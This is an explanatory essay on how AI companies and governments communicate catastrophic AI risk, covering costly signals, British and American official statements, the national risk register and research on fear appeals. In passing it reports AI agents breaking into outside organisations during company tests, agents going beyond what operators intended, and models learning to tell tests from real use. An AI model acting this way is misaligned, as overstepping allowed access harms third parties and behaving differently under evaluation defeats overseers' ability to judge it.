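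It is also unclear whether fear is good for business. Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that airlines found it worse to name a fear about themselves than to say nothing. Jensen Huang, whose very successful company Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on, has decided not to market through fear. In September he gave the opposite advice from Amodei's, which was to "run as fast as you can" (Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026)).

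### Warnings may shape the rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leaders get rules written for their own benefit. He argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of audits and evaluators but small ones cannot. A $10 million audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion and all the revenue of one earning $10 million. Yann LeCun has made similar arguments, according to Daily Sabah.

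This theory gained some support in October, when Politico reported on a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. By Tech Trenches' account, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, possibly including parts of the California law that Anthropic had endorsed. Two days after the full text appeared, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law. In his November essay, Amodei then said that states should be free to go further than Congress in most areas.

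The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of capture, arguing that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry (UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026)). The leaked draft is a counterexample, since Anthropic had not meant the public to see it. Amodei's public plan would spare most small firms, because it covers only companies at or near the frontier, but it would still burden newcomers trying to reach it. Sacks has interests too, as a venture capitalist and an adviser to a president who opposes new AI rules.

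The companies may also be influencing which dangers people discuss. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, says the real danger is already present in job losses, surveillance and concentrated power. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, similarly argues in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) that the companies are more comfortable with talk of unproven threats than of data centres, hacking incidents or AI in warfare. This is a fair criticism of how the companies divide their attention, but it doesn't show that the future threats are imaginary. The hacking incidents Shoker mentions are also one of Amodei's two reasons for worry.

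### Warnings may shift the blame

After a disaster, a company that had asked for regulation could tell a court or an angry public that it had warned of the danger and nobody acted. Sacks mocked this attitude in June, writing that Anthropic wanted "the government to save us from... you". Companies already protect themselves this way with investors, who find it harder to claim that a company misled them about a danger if its prospectus described that danger. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic listed its training delay as a risk factor in its prospectus a month before Amodei presented the delay to the public as a safety measure.

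California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that it had failed to contain experimental systems, which OpenAI disputes (TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*). A public warning could hurt a company in such a case, because it shows that the company foresaw the danger and went ahead. Amodei also wants any new law to leave companies liable for damage even when they have complied with it, which suggests that he isn't mainly looking for legal cover.

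### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

AI companies have twice attracted wide attention by holding back a model they called dangerous. In 2019 OpenAI kept GPT-2, an early text-writing model, from general release. Amodei led the research team that built it. OpenAI later released the model, and little happened except that people became more curious about the company, the columnist Parmy Olson recalls in The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected companies, including Apple and Amazon, because the model could find unknown flaws in operating systems, browsers and other software.

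The two warnings rested on different evidence, although they drew similar publicity and Olson treats the second as a repeat of the first. OpenAI feared what people might do with GPT-2. Anthropic said that Mythos had already found specific flaws, and the maker of an operating system can check whether a reported flaw exists. Later events also differed, since Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the same line, was among the models that broke into outside organisations during Anthropic's tests.

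GPT-2 is still a reason for caution about the next such announcement, because OpenAI withheld a model that turned out to be harmless. This does not show that OpenAI was lying in 2019, just as someone who evacuates a building over a smell of gas and finds no leak has probably made an honest mistake.

### Cheap warnings and costly acts

Economists call an act a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that people would rarely make without a good reason. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why such acts are more informative than warnings. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

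Imagine 1,000 AI companies, 100 of which have models that pose a catastrophic danger. Before hearing anything, you should give any one of them a 10% chance of being dangerous. Suppose a company would issue a public warning with probability 0.8 if its models were dangerous and 0.6 if they were not, since warnings also bring publicity and influence. You would then hear 80 warnings from the dangerous companies and 540 from the other 900. Only 80 of the 620 warnings come from a dangerous company, so a warning raises your belief from 10% to about 13%:

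(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.13

Now suppose a company gives up something valuable, such as months of sales. If a company would do this with probability 0.4 when the danger is real and 0.05 when it isn't, 40 of the 100 dangerous companies would do it, and so would 45 of the 900 others. The probability that a company making this sacrifice is dangerous would then be 40 out of 85, or about 47%. Even dangerous companies make the sacrifice less often than they issue a warning, but it is better evidence because it is eight times as likely when the danger is real, while a warning is only a third more likely.

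A second warning adds little if the speaker loses little by giving it. Two independent warnings of this kind would bring the figure to about 16%, but Altman's reply in September was not independent, because he was answering Amodei.

In practice, a costly act shows most directly that a company believes in the danger, and the company could be mistaken. The act may also prove little if the company had an ordinary business reason for it.

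### What the pauses cost

The table applies this test to six decisions. The details come mainly from Tech Trenches, TheWrap, UA.News and Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*.

| Decision | What the company gave up | What weakens the signal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withholds GPT-2, 2019 | Wider use of an early model | It gained publicity and later released the model |
| Anthropic restricts Mythos, February to June 2026 | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | It gained publicity, and selected large companies had access |
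| OpenAI pauses work on most of its capable models, September 2026 | An unspecified "competitive cost" | The pause followed a security failure |
| OpenAI rules out a stock market listing in 2026 | A chance to raise money from the public | It may have had other reasons to wait |
| Anthropic delays pretraining, November 2026 | At least six weeks | The delay also protects Anthropic's property |
| Anthropic bars each new frontier model from capability research for its first 14 days | Two weeks of help from its best model | Anthropic polices the rule and exempts safety work |

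The Mythos restriction is probably the strongest signal of the six, if Amodei's estimate is roughly right. Four months is a long time in an industry where, he says, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But he made the estimate himself, on X, months after the event.

The six-week delay is weaker evidence than the headlines implied. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" and said no security incident had prompted it. One purpose was to protect the model's weights, the files that contain everything it has learned, from theft, which any company would want to do even if it thought catastrophe impossible. Anthropic continued smaller research projects during the delay and had released two new models on 9 November. Its shares were up more than 10% on the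 day of the announcement, though an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forces some funds to buy it. If a company with harmless models would accept such a delay with probability 0.2 instead of 0.05, the 47% in the example falls to 18%.

Outsiders can't confirm the dates either. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, but accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. METR, which spent August to October inside Anthropic, found that the company's AI was improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Amodei gave this acceleration as his reason for calling for a slowdown, but ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) presented it as contradicting those calls. Either way, Anthropic had not slowed down by the end of October.

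OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 could be a strong signal that its warnings are sincere, because the company needs a great deal of capital and gave safety as its reason. Its claim to have moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work could be another. But a company whose agents had just broken into other organisations would need better security anyway, to keep its customers and limit its legal exposure.

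A company's warning is harder to believe when it weakens its safety pledges. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic divided its safety guidelines in February into things it will refuse to do whatever its rivals do and things it thinks the whole industry should avoid but won't commit to avoiding alone. This doesn't show that Anthropic stopped believing in the danger, because competition gives a company a reason to weaken its pledges whether or not it is worried. But promises of the second kind require little of Anthropic. Its June offer to pause if every rival did also required little, since Anthropic could expect never to have to keep it.

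In June, a post on Willison (2026) proposed a more demanding test, in which the company with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier AI research and would let everyone else use it. Its writer opposes slowing down and wanted to show what a company would do if it were sincere about doing so. Anthropic's 14-day rule is a very mild version of the first commitment. A simpler improvement would be to let the embedded evaluators publish training schedules and confirm each pause, so that the public doesn't have to rely on a company's word. Amodei has conceded the underlying problem, writing of Anthropic's risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

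### Profiting from a claim does not make it false

A warning can be true even if its maker profits from giving it, though some people assume otherwise. A roofer who says your roof leaks will profit from the repair, but you would be foolish to conclude that the roof is sound. You would look in the attic or ask a roofer who isn't bidding for the job.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A motive to exaggerate makes a warning more likely when there is no danger, so the warning is weaker evidence of danger. If the companies would warn just as often either way, the warning is no evidence at all and the estimate stays at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if the companies were more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was, and none of the critics has shown that. A company's good news should be discounted in the same way.

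Readers who discount what the companies say still have evidence from other sources, such as Hugging Face's account of the attack and surveys of researchers outside those companies. Independent analysts disagree about what this evidence shows. In ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), Sauvik Das of Carnegie Mellon University said that the media hype existential risk beyond its likelihood. Peter Slattery of MIT gave the loss-of-control scenario some credence but stressed how uncertain it was.

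### Whether the public believes them

Most Americans seem to distrust the companies and share their worry. In a CNBC and Generation Lab survey, more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% distrusted Altman and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta (The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026)). The results appeared in August, before the pacing essays, so the survey could not measure reactions to those essays. Years of earlier warnings had not made Amodei more trusted than Altman or Zuckerberg, though the three figures are close enough that the warnings may not have made him much less trusted either.

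A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, asked about the warnings more directly. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Of those polled, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% said it would be a bad thing. But 73% worried that the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

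These answers are consistent with each other. Someone who thinks AI companies are reckless has good reason to want them to slow down, even without believing Amodei's warnings. Public concern was also growing well before 2026. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, according to Pew Research Center figures in IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*. The polls therefore can't show that the executives' warnings caused the support for a slowdown. There is little support for leaving safety to the companies, since most people in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting the standards.

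## What governments tell the public

People who want officials to set the standards also depend on those officials to describe the danger. Governments don't sell AI models, and they can ask intelligence agencies and their own testers about them, so they could in principle give a more neutral account than the companies. But they want the jobs and investment that AI might bring, and they have elections to win. Britain is a good first case because its ministers have talked about extinction in public since 2023 and have to answer written questions from Parliament.

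### Sunak's speech of October 2023

On 26 October 2023, a week before Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak spoke at the Royal Society in London. Much of *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) is informative. He said that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons, and that in the most unlikely but extreme cases humanity could lose control of it completely. He quoted a statement by hundreds of AI experts that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and added that other experts think it will never happen. Many listeners probably learned from him that only the developers were testing AI for safety, and that even they didn't always understand what their models might become able to do.

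Sunak also tried to calm people, saying this was not a risk that they "need to be losing sleep over right now". He offered the public "peace of mind" three times, and again a week later in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023).

Sunak's line about sleep could mean that the danger is improbable, that it is far away, or that worrying about it does no good. He gave no figure or date that would let anyone check the first two claims. That same month, the median answer in the survey by Grace and colleagues was 5%. It is fair to call that "unlikely", but a patient with a 5% chance of dying in an operation might well lose sleep over it. Calling the danger unlikely is therefore not enough to justify telling people not to lose sleep.

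Sunak backed his promise to keep people safe with some spending. He cited £100 million for a taskforce, announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models, and said that Britain was doing far more than other countries. Even if it was, that might not have been enough to keep people safe. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and he announced no power to stop the release of a dangerous model. Britain's testers would rely on the access that companies had agreed to give them.

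The UK government also published a discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, which explains loss of control better than the speech does. It says an AI system would need both a tendency to reduce human control and the ability to succeed against people trying to stop it. *Frontier AI* judges that the systems of 2023 lacked that ability. It calls a catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk" and gives no probability. Sunak had introduced the government's reports as "our analysis", but this one opens by stating that it does not represent government policy, so readers couldn't tell what the government itself believed.

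### Opportunity replaces safety

In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance told the AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Days later, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name suggests threats from hackers and hostile states, but a company can also lose control of its own system with no enemy involved. The institute kept working on loss of control, as its November 2026 letter to the prime minister showed, so the renaming changed its public label more than its research.

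President Trump went much further in September 2026. By phone, he told an audience in Los Angeles that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*. He also called efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" (Associated Press, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*, 2026). By 14 September he had pushed back against calls for safety rules three times in three days (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). A guardrail here is any rule or device that keeps AI from doing serious harm. A strong, smart president might choose good guardrails, but the public can't learn from Trump's claim what such a president would do if a model started to copy itself.

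In November, shortly after Democrats won the midterm elections, Trump told CBS that the risks were manageable and that he didn't "mind guardrails", according to The Indian Express' *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*. Within two weeks he told leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then said that the United States would oppose "any form of robust regulation", according to Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*. He didn't say what the bad elements were or how anyone would manage them without robust regulation.

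Trump also calls AI "superintelligence", because he thinks the word "artificial" makes it sound fake. This could confuse people, because Sunak used the same term for a hypothetical kind of AI that might escape human control, and most warnings about extinction concern that kind. If an office chatbot is also called superintelligence, listeners might reasonably conclude that the AI experts feared has arrived and is harmless.

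Four days before the Shenzhen speech, the United States and nine partner countries signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to Hindustan Times, the declaration aims to protect sensitive technology, critical infrastructure and supply chains. It would make AI harder to steal, which is useful but does not limit what AI might do.

### Britain starts to warn

On 7 September 2026, Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, sent Parliament a written statement, *Artificial intelligence update*, about the summer's incidents in which AI agents had gone beyond what their operators intended (Narayan, 2026). He first praised AI's economic promise, then explained the problem clearly: operators gave an agent a task and left it alone for hours or days, and the agent chose its own way of completing it. He also disclosed that the AI Security Institute had reported an incident of its own.

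Other ministers were vaguer. Lord Goldsmith asked what the government was discussing with other countries about regulating superintelligent AI. Lord Wood's reply, in *Artificial Intelligence* (Goldsmith and Wood, 2026), mentioned "enormous potential" and "serious risks" and described how Britain shares information with its partners, but didn't mention superintelligence or any talks about international rules. Wood said that existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use, for example when a hospital uses it to read scans. It is unclear whether that approach would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a company's internal test.

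The tone changed on 30 November, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question prime ministers. He read out parts of a letter that the AI Security Institute had sent him over the weekend. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. Burnham added that AI was at a "tipping point" where it could start to cause significant harm, but could also be "a major force for good", as LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause 'significant harm' without new rules* reported.

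This was more candid than Sunak's speech in one respect, because Burnham passed on his experts' doubts along with their conclusion and didn't tell anyone how to feel. But he gave no probability, and "tipping point" sounds more definite than the institute's wording. He also disclosed that a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions had been "enabled using AI tools". He inferred this from the speed and nature of the attack, and the authorities did not yet know who was behind it. If his inference is right, the attack is probably evidence of misuse, though a listener could easily have taken it as evidence that AI was escaping control.

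In 2023, a prime minister told people not to lose sleep over the risk of human extinction from AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published by the Prime Minister's Office, led with the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. Later that week, an interviewer asked Narayan, the AI minister, about an expert who said that the possibility of human extinction kept her up at night. He replied, "I'm incredibly worried about it," according to LBC's *AI minister says he's worried about risk of human extinction*.

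Narayan then said the long-term answer was to build AI in Britain, shaped by British values. That might make the country less dependent on foreign companies, but he didn't explain how it would make extinction less likely. One more country building powerful AI could also make the race worse.

### Official findings that few people read

The most informative official statements tend to be the least visible. Narayan's September statement included an AI Security Institute finding that the length of hacking tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, if the best model could manage a one-hour task, its successor a year later could manage a five-hour one, and the newest models were improving even faster. Readers learn much more from this than from "rapidly advancing", the phrase ministers usually prefer. But the finding appeared in a written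 statement to Parliament, where most people were unlikely to see it.

The International AI Safety Report has a similar problem. It grew out of Sunak's 2023 proposal for a global panel of experts, modelled on the one that assesses climate science for the United Nations. According to the summary in AI Governance Tracker's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the experts found that current systems lacked the abilities needed for a full loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. Models were also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use, which makes the first finding less certain. The report came out early in the year, before the summer's break-ins. It is written for governments, so citizens would usually hear of it through a minister or a journalist.

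### Why officials calm people

Officials keep mentioning investment, which is good evidence that it is a motive. Sunak said that leading on safe AI would attract jobs and investment, and he advertised Britain's tax and visa rules in the same speech. The UK government's discussion paper described the "overarching risk" as a loss of trust in AI, and of its trustworthiness, that would permanently deny people its benefits. This is an odd risk to rank above bioweapons and a permanent loss of human control. In 2026, Narayan wrote that seizing the opportunity "requires confidence in and understanding of the technology". These texts show that officials thought the economy needed public confidence, but it is an inference that anyone softened a warning to protect that confidence.

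Trump is equally open about rivalry with China. He told CBS that if America didn't have AI, China would, and that he wouldn't accept rules that put his country in "a deep second position". He has also suggested that critics of AI may be helping China. He justifies this partly by claiming that China has no guardrails, which is an exaggeration, because China has had rules for public chatbots since 2023.

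The evidence that officials fear panic is much weaker. Sunak said he didn't want to be "alarmist". Oliver Dowden, his deputy, had told the BBC that the year's list of national risks "isn't supposed to be alarmist" (BBC's *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*). Neither said he expected people to panic, and they may have been more worried about looking foolish if nothing happened.

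Officials may also stay calm because they have no remedy to offer. Sunak asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they didn't yet fully understand. Both prime ministers gave their strongest warnings when they had something to announce. Sunak had his institute and summit, and Burnham had a new Cabinet committee and a plan to use Britain's year leading the G20 group of large economies to agree a "Manchester compact" on AI (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). Two speeches are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that politicians dislike describing a danger without a plan for it.

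### Why officials warn

Expert advice is the clearest influence. Burnham received the AI Security Institute's letter over a weekend and read it aloud on the Monday. He also admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had done so. His warning came after four months of briefings and an attack on one of his own departments, and the simplest explanation is that he believed it. Advice doesn't determine what a leader will say, though. Trump also has intelligence agencies to advise him, although the institute's American counterpart has a budget of only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British one.

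Legislators can make ministers disclose things they hadn't volunteered. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next list of national risks would include a loss of control over AI. He made no promise in his answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), but he revealed that the science department's own AI risk register includes such scenarios. Answering a question put to that department on the same day, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that many experts take the possibility seriously. Voters may also influence what governments say. Trump softened his tone just after an election defeat for his party, but the link is an inference, and the change lasted barely two weeks.

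No official has admitted to warning people in order to avoid blame later, but the incentive is clear. After a disaster, newspapers would quote Sunak's line about sleep. However, a warning can also be used against the person who gave it. If Burnham's experts turn out to be right and he has done little, the committee's transcript will show that he knew about the risk.

### AI and pandemics in the risk register

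The National Risk Register is the public version of the British government's assessment of the emergencies the country might face. The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out in July 2026 and is meant for emergency planners, businesses and charities. Households get separate advice on a website called Prepare.

The register treats pandemics as a specific emergency that people can plan for. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) puts the chance of one within five years at 5–25% and gives it the highest impact score. In its reasonable worst case, half the population falls ill. The Cabinet Office estimated in an earlier edition that this could cause up to 840,000 deaths if nothing slowed the spread. The guide also suggests preparations, such as planning for long staff absences. The government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025) gives more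 detail on diseases.

AI has no such entry. The guide mentions that AI makes cyberattacks faster and easier, and otherwise classes it as a "chronic" risk, meaning one that does damage gradually over many years. The UK government assesses chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Its AI entry covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and lost jobs. Bioweapons get one line in a diagram of related risks. The entry has no likelihood score and no scenario in which people lose control of AI. The 2023 register was similar. The BBC reported that it included warnings that AI could spread misinformation or make the economy less competitive. Sunak spoke about the risk of extinction from AI a few months later.

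This classification makes sense for lost jobs, which would build up over years, but much less for a swarm of agents that breaks into a company over a weekend. The lack of past cases is not a good reason to leave AI out either, since officials score the risk of a nuclear miscalculation between other countries even though no such mistake has ever led to a nuclear exchange.

A rough calculation shows what a score might look like. The Delphi panel's five-year estimates for AI weapons and cyberattacks were 12% with affordable safeguards and 21% without new ones. The register assesses malicious risks over two years. If the danger were constant over time, the two-year figures would be about 5% and 9%:

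1 − (1 − 0.12)^(2/5) ≈ 0.05

1 − (1 − 0.21)^(2/5) ≈ 0.09

Both of the panel's estimates fall within the 5–25% band that officials use for pandemics, or at its edge. Officials should not print these estimates in the register, because the panel was estimating risk to the whole world and used a different definition of catastrophe. But the estimates suggest that AI is missing from the register because of how officials sort risks, not because anyone has shown the danger to be small.

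### What a citizen could learn

The table shows what a British reader could learn from these official sources alone.

| | Pandemic | Catastrophic AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Half the population ill, and up to 840,000 deaths in an earlier edition | Ministers have mentioned extinction, but no published scenario gives numbers |
| Likelihood | 5–25% within five years | "Unlikely" in 2023, no figure since |
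| Uncertainty | The share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than half | Experts disagree, and the AI Security Institute is "highly uncertain" |
| Protective action | Advice for businesses, charities and households | Household precautions against cyberattacks, but none against loss of control |

An American who relied on Trump's statements would know less about the risks, and might think there were none. Citizens of both countries face largely the same models from the same companies, so the difference between "hoax" and "incredibly worried" comes from the politicians rather than the technology.

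The problem in the last row of the table is the hardest to fix. In July, the British government announced a campaign to help households prepare for cyberattacks, floods and severe weather, and the minister Darren Jones said that "we can all play our part" (Defence Online, 2026). No household precaution would help against an AI system that had escaped its developer. Citizens can only press others to act, and to do that they need to know what the developers know. Burnham wants an international agreement that developers should tell the public about the risks and report incidents quickly. He hopes to have it signed in November 2027.

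## How messages change perceived risk

An agreement like that would give people more information, but it would not determine how worried they became. Road crashes kill more than a million people a year, yet most of us get into a car without thinking about the danger. Psychologists have studied for half a century why some dangers frighten people more than others that kill far more people. In the past few years, several teams have also tested messages about AI.

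### Dread and the unknown

In the 1970s and 1980s, the American psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nerve gas, on qualities such as how new they were and how much people could control their exposure. Many of these ratings rose and fell together, so the researchers could summarise them with two factors. Dread risk is high when a hazard feels uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, and threatens people who didn't choose it or who gain little from it. Unknown risk is high when a hazard is new, invisible, poorly understood by scientists or slow to show its effects. Dread risk was the better predictor of how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted governments to regulate it.

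Nuclear power scored high on both factors. In one early comparison, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Risk experts, whose rankings followed annual deaths more closely, put it 20th.

A runaway AI system would have almost every feature that raises dread and unknown risk. Nobody could control it, it might kill people who had never used AI, and even its makers can't fully explain how such systems work. A scam email written by AI has hardly any of these features. Slovic's early studies came long before modern AI, so this paragraph applies his theory rather than reporting his findings.

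A writer can make a risk more or less frightening without changing the death toll. "AI could contribute to a million deaths" would frighten most readers less than "An AI system that its makers can't understand or switch off could kill a million people who never agreed to take the risk." A writer who wanted to reassure readers could call AI "software that engineers test and update".

Many people reasonably think that a risk somebody else imposes on them is worse than an equal risk they choose, so it would be a mistake to treat dread as an error that better education would remove.

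### Distance and vividness

A danger also worries people less when it feels remote from their own lives. Psychologists call this remoteness psychological distance. A danger can feel distant because it lies in the future, happens far away, affects strangers or seems unlikely. For most people, an AI takeover is distant in at least two of these ways, and it is hard to picture because it has never happened.

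Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that this is one reason warnings of extinction have not produced a mass movement. They contrast AI with nuclear war. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, affected public opinion, and they think it could do so because many people still remembered the ruined cities of the Second World War.

They also blame a common failure to grasp exponential growth. At the AI Security Institute's five-month doubling time for hacking tasks, the best model would go from one-hour tasks to about 28-hour tasks in two years. Someone who expected an extra hour every five months would guess about six hours.

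In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce psychological distance by having people write themselves into a crisis. Their system collects details about a participant's life, and language models use them to plan a story in which some event disrupts it. The participant then writes the story while a model suggests the next few words. The researchers ran two experiments, one on science funding with 1,007 participants and one on a cyberattack on satellites with 894, and neither was about AI risk. In the funding experiment, participants who wrote about the crisis described having to wait 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to training grants. In both experiments, some participants instead read an expert-written story on the same subject, and others used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

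Writing the personalised story made both risks feel closer than reading the expert-written story did, by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. With a difference of this size, the risk would feel closer to the average participant who wrote a personalised story than to roughly 64% of those who read the expert's.

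The effects on policy attitudes differed much more, at 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Compared with unrelated writing, the effect on attitudes to science funding was only 0.10 and could have been due to chance. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger change for satellites because people are less divided on the subject. But they also used a longer set of attitude questions in the satellite experiment, which may explain part of the difference. Making a risk feel close does not necessarily change people's views on what to do about it.

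Describing a single victim can also make a danger easier to picture. In another online experiment, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia each read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes or the design of chemical weapons. Some stories followed one victim, while others used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Both kinds raised readers' concern, but the stories about a victim raised it more.

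The researchers think vividness explains the difference. That is plausible but less certain than the main result, because they asked readers how vivid the stories were and did not vary vividness separately. The most compelling story was about someone harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future. A writer can apparently make a harm vivid before it happens, but reading such a story doesn't help people judge how likely the attack is.

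### One probability in several formats

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of human extinction from AI is 5% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100. A communicator could also call this 1 in 20 or, if the danger stayed constant, about 0.07% a year:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/74) ≈ 0.0007

These are the same risk, but "1 in 20" sounds worse than "5%" to many people, and "0.07% a year" sounds like almost nothing.

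A risk of "1 in 20" can seem greater than a risk of "5%", partly because it makes the bad case easier to imagine. Slovic and two colleagues tested this in 2000 with clinicians deciding whether to discharge a psychiatric patient. Some read that patients like this one had a 20% chance of becoming violent, and others read that 20 out of every 100 such patients would become violent. About twice as many clinicians in the second group refused to discharge the patient, perhaps because they pictured 20 violent people.

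The annual figure seems small because people tend to treat very low probabilities as zero, and few add up the risk over the years. Slovic and colleagues found something similar with seat belts in the 1970s. The chance of dying on any one car journey is tiny, but people favoured seat belts more when they considered the chance over a lifetime of driving.

Each format can also mislead. A reader might take "1 in 20" to mean that one person in 20 will die, when in this example either everyone dies or nobody does. The annual figure is correct only if the danger is constant, which few AI experts would accept. If all the danger fell in the next ten years, the risk would be about 0.5% a year during that decade and zero afterwards. It is usually better to give the total probability with the period it covers, and to add an annual rate only if the person who made the estimate thinks the danger is spread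 evenly.

### Fear and efficacy

Some frightened people try to deal with the danger, while others try to stop feeling afraid. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts research by Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach, who in 1953 described people avoiding thoughts about a frightening topic, turning against the person who raised it, or playing down the threat.

In the 1990s, the communication researcher Kim Witte tried to explain when each reaction occurs. Her extended parallel process model, as summarised in *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions*, has two main components, threat and efficacy. Threat is how severe a danger seems and how likely it seems to affect the person hearing about it. Efficacy is the person's belief that a response would work and that they can carry it out.

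People who receive a warning first judge the threat, and lose interest if it seems minor or irrelevant. If it frightens them, they consider whether they can do anything about it. If they think they can, they usually try, which Witte calls danger control. Otherwise, they are more likely to avoid the subject or decide that the warning is exaggerated, which she calls fear control.

Two people might read that AI has made it easier to break into bank accounts. One knows how to turn on two-step login and does it that evening. The other doesn't know what that is and stops reading articles about hacking.

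Loss of control over AI is a difficult case for this theory, because citizens can only press others to act. Most people can write to their legislator, but they may doubt that one letter would make a difference. A campaigner would therefore need to convince them that political pressure works, perhaps by citing a law that passed because enough people asked for it.

The largest test of these ideas is *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that combined the results of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. On average, a fear appeal moved people's attitudes, intentions or behaviour 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction, enough to put the average recipient above about 61% of the comparison group. This effect is modest, but it could still matter in a campaign that reached millions.

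Fear appeals worked better with a statement about efficacy, as Witte would expect. But they did not backfire without one, so the meta-analysis contradicts the stronger claim that fear without efficacy makes things worse. Tannenbaum and colleagues also found no support for the idea that very frightening messages work less well than moderately frightening ones. Messages were more effective when they presented the danger as severe and likely to affect the audience, and when they recommended doing something once, such as getting a vaccination, instead of repeatedly, such as exercising. Fear might therefore be less useful for getting people to press governments about AI for ten years than for getting them to sign a petition.

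There are several reasons not to apply the 0.29 directly to AI:

- The experiments ran from 1962 to 2014, according to the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015). They could not have tested warnings about today's AI.
- Only 71 of the 248 samples included a direct measure of fear. As Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, explained in Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), the studies compared people who saw more and less frightening material, which is different from comparing frightened people with calm ones.
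- Much of this research concerns things that people can do for their own protection, such as cancer screening. Someone who goes for a scan gets the benefit even if nobody else does, but a voter who wants AI regulation needs millions of others to agree.

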